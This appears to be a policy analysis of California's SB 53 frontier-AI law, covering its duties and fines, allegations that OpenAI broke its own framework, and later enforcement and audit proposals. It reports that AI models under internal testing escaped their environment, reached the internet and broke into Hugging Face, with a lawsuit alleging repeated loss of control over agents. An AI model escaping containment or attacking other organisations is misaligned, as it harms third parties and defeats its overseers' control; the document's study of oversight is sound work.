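SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that total includes any later fine-tuning. A company with annual revenue above $500 million counts as a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties. Its framework must describe how it identifies, reduces and governs catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally.

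| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish a report on a new model, with a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment | All frontier developers, with the risk summary required of large ones | Before or at release |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery |
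| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets |

The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It covers missing documents, false statements that the law forbids, unreported incidents and a company's failure to follow its own framework. A customer or campaign group that notices a broken promise can publicise it, but only the state's Attorney General can sue under this law.

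A developer might promise in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for the ability to help build biological weapons. SB 53 does not require outside testing, but if the developer releases a model without it, the Attorney General can sue for the broken promise without proving that the model was dangerous. This is an advantage because the danger is hard to measure.

The Attorney General still has to learn of a violation. Employees are an obvious source, and SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against those who report serious dangers or violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the changes included removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and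 making the summaries of internal-use risks confidential, so the state can read them but outside critics cannot.

### What a $1 million fine can deter

The smallest company that must publish a framework has revenue of about $500 million a year, or $1.37 million a day. In less than 18 hours, it would take in enough to pay the maximum fine for one violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would take in that amount in about 26 minutes.

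The chance of being fined matters as well. If a company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the Attorney General will discover a violation, sue and win the maximum, its expected fine is a quarter of $1 million, or $250,000. Now suppose that the smallest covered company expects a new model to bring in a tenth of its revenue, about $137,000 a day. Delaying the release by two days to finish a promised test would cost $274,000, which is more than the expected fine. (The delay would cost less if customers simply bought the model later.)

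Safeguards have other drawbacks too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI blamed stronger security for "great cost and delays to frontier research". An earlier draft of SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million. On the same assumptions, the expected fine would have been $2.5 million, enough to outweigh about 18 days' delay.

This arithmetic leaves out several things a company has reason to fear:

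- The maximum applies to each violation, so a company that breaks the same promise with every release could face several fines.
- A lawsuit can damage a company's reputation with business customers, investors and its own staff. No figures exist for how large this effect would be under SB 53.
- Evidence that a company ignored its own safety policy could help somebody else sue it. The $1 million limit would not apply to a claim for damages under another law.

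A fine of this size is unlikely to deter a company that expects a large profit from breaking its framework, but it may be enough to make a company finish paperwork it would otherwise neglect, since the paperwork costs little to complete.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 more than once. The first case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its main internal safety policy. The Midas Project argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

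In February, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the Midas Project had misread the policy. The company said the policy required extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI also conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model. If a company can settle what its promise means in a document released with the product, it keeps much of the freedom the law was supposed to remove.

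The next allegation was easier for outsiders to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, the company assigns a risk tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards it must use.

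In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, including by failing to publish a promised assessment of loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no risk tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document described how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

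OpenAI had tested these models under the Preparedness Framework. It gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk and, according to Fortune, paused some internal work on the model until it could strengthen security. By the company's own account, this older policy changed its behaviour. But the Midas Project points out that the framework has no category for loss of control, so the tests could not fully replace the missing assessment.

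A court would have to decide whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers privately and, if so, whether it also had to publish them. It would then have to decide how to count the violations. Three releases with four missing tiers each could mean twelve violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million. Counting each release once would reduce the maximum to $3 million. By early December 2026, the Attorney General had not announced a penalty under SB 53 for either allegation.

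### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover it.

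Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the break-in below the reporting threshold. That position is understandable given how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it injures or kills someone. A catastrophic risk counts once it causes harm, but the threshold for catastrophe is 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. A serious data breach can fall far below that threshold.

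Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. This seems closer to what happened, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Late in the bill's passage, the legislature had also narrowed some categories to incidents that caused actual harm. That spares companies from reporting minor faults, but also excludes many near misses that could warn a regulator before somebody is hurt.

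SB 53 was also designed mainly around the release of models. A developer must publish its report on a model only when it releases the model. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so this requirement did not yet apply to them. SB 1047, a vetoed predecessor, would have required yearly independent audits and, before training began, safety measures that included the ability to shut a model down.

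In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin notes that OpenAI had opposed the law and was the first major AI company to request changes to it.

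The request would close the gap that the July incident exposed, but it defines serious incidents narrowly. A model that disabled its developer's own monitoring without touching another organisation's data might not count. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the amendment, though that doesn't make it a bad one. The company was already paying for stronger safeguards, and a tougher law could force its competitors to do the same.

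### Suing under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, chiefly under laws other than SB 53. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53.

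OpenAI's written promises are still central to the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

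No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). OpenAI also said it took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

The suit shows that a published assurance can expose a company to legal action even when a specialised law does not cover the incident. It could also lead to more than a fine, because Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the risky conduct. But the case began four months after the break-in, and Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A promise is much less useful as evidence if the company controls the records that would show whether the promise was kept.

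### Will companies promise less?

If a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise but not for leaving it out, its lawyers have a reason to make the framework vague. "We will test every model for this ability before release" might become "we will conduct appropriate evaluations". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are." OpenAI's experience gives other companies some reason to choose vague wording. Ambiguous wording gave it a defence over GPT-5.3-Codex, while the specific tiers in its later framework gave critics something easy to check.

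SB 53 limits this strategy a little. A framework must address the subjects listed in the law, so a company cannot leave out a difficult one. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics can then compare the two versions and ask why the company dropped a promise, but they cannot make the company restore it.

OpenAI published its four categories and three tiers after SB 53 took effect, so the threat of fines has not stopped all specific commitments. This is weak evidence, however, because it comes from one company, and OpenAI wrote the document for European requirements as well. It would be more dependable for the state to specify what every framework must contain. But a detailed standard could soon be out of date, and companies might then spend their effort on tests that no longer reveal the main dangers.

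### Will courts mistake a policy for compliance?

Employment law gives another reason for doubt. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the American sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied federal court decisions on workplace discrimination. They found that judges increasingly treated structures such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures as evidence that an employer had complied with the law, often without examining whether the structures worked. Employers had helped to define compliance by adopting these structures.

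The same thing could happen with AI. If a framework promises "robust monitoring", a judge may accept the company's monitoring team, procedures and reports as proof that the company kept its promise, even if the team regularly missed dangerous behaviour.

SB 53 offers some protection because it makes publishing a framework and complying with it separate duties, so a company accused of breaking its framework cannot defend itself merely by showing that it has one. An Attorney General with investigators and subpoena powers is also better placed to challenge a company's account than most employees suing over discrimination. But these advantages help most when the company's promise is specific. If the company promises only "robust" monitoring, the court has to decide what that means, and the company's own experts may know more about the subject than anyone else in the case.

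A newer California law, SB 813, creates a similar risk with audits. It sets up a voluntary system in which state-approved organisations can check AI models. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a completed audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if somebody later sues the company over harm. That wording lets a judge look beyond the certificate but does not ensure that the judge will.

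### Who will check?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing quickly. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

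The report is more critical of the checking, and concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state agency that receives incident reports, so they know the system well, but some have a stake in it.

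California's plans for auditors will not fill the gap soon. SB 813's criteria for approving organisations are due in May 2027, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to have an audit.

Two days after Bonta filed his suit, Governor Gavin Newsom's office proposed much stricter rules in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It would also expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. These changes would address vague frameworks and the lack of checks before release, but they are only recommendations, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

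Federal agencies can also penalise a company over what it has published. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company's published safety claims could become evidence against it.

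In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement implements a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Auditors hired by the companies they audit have the same conflict of interest that led Gujarat's auditors to misreport pollution, so the reliability of these audits will depend largely on whether anyone independently rechecks the results.
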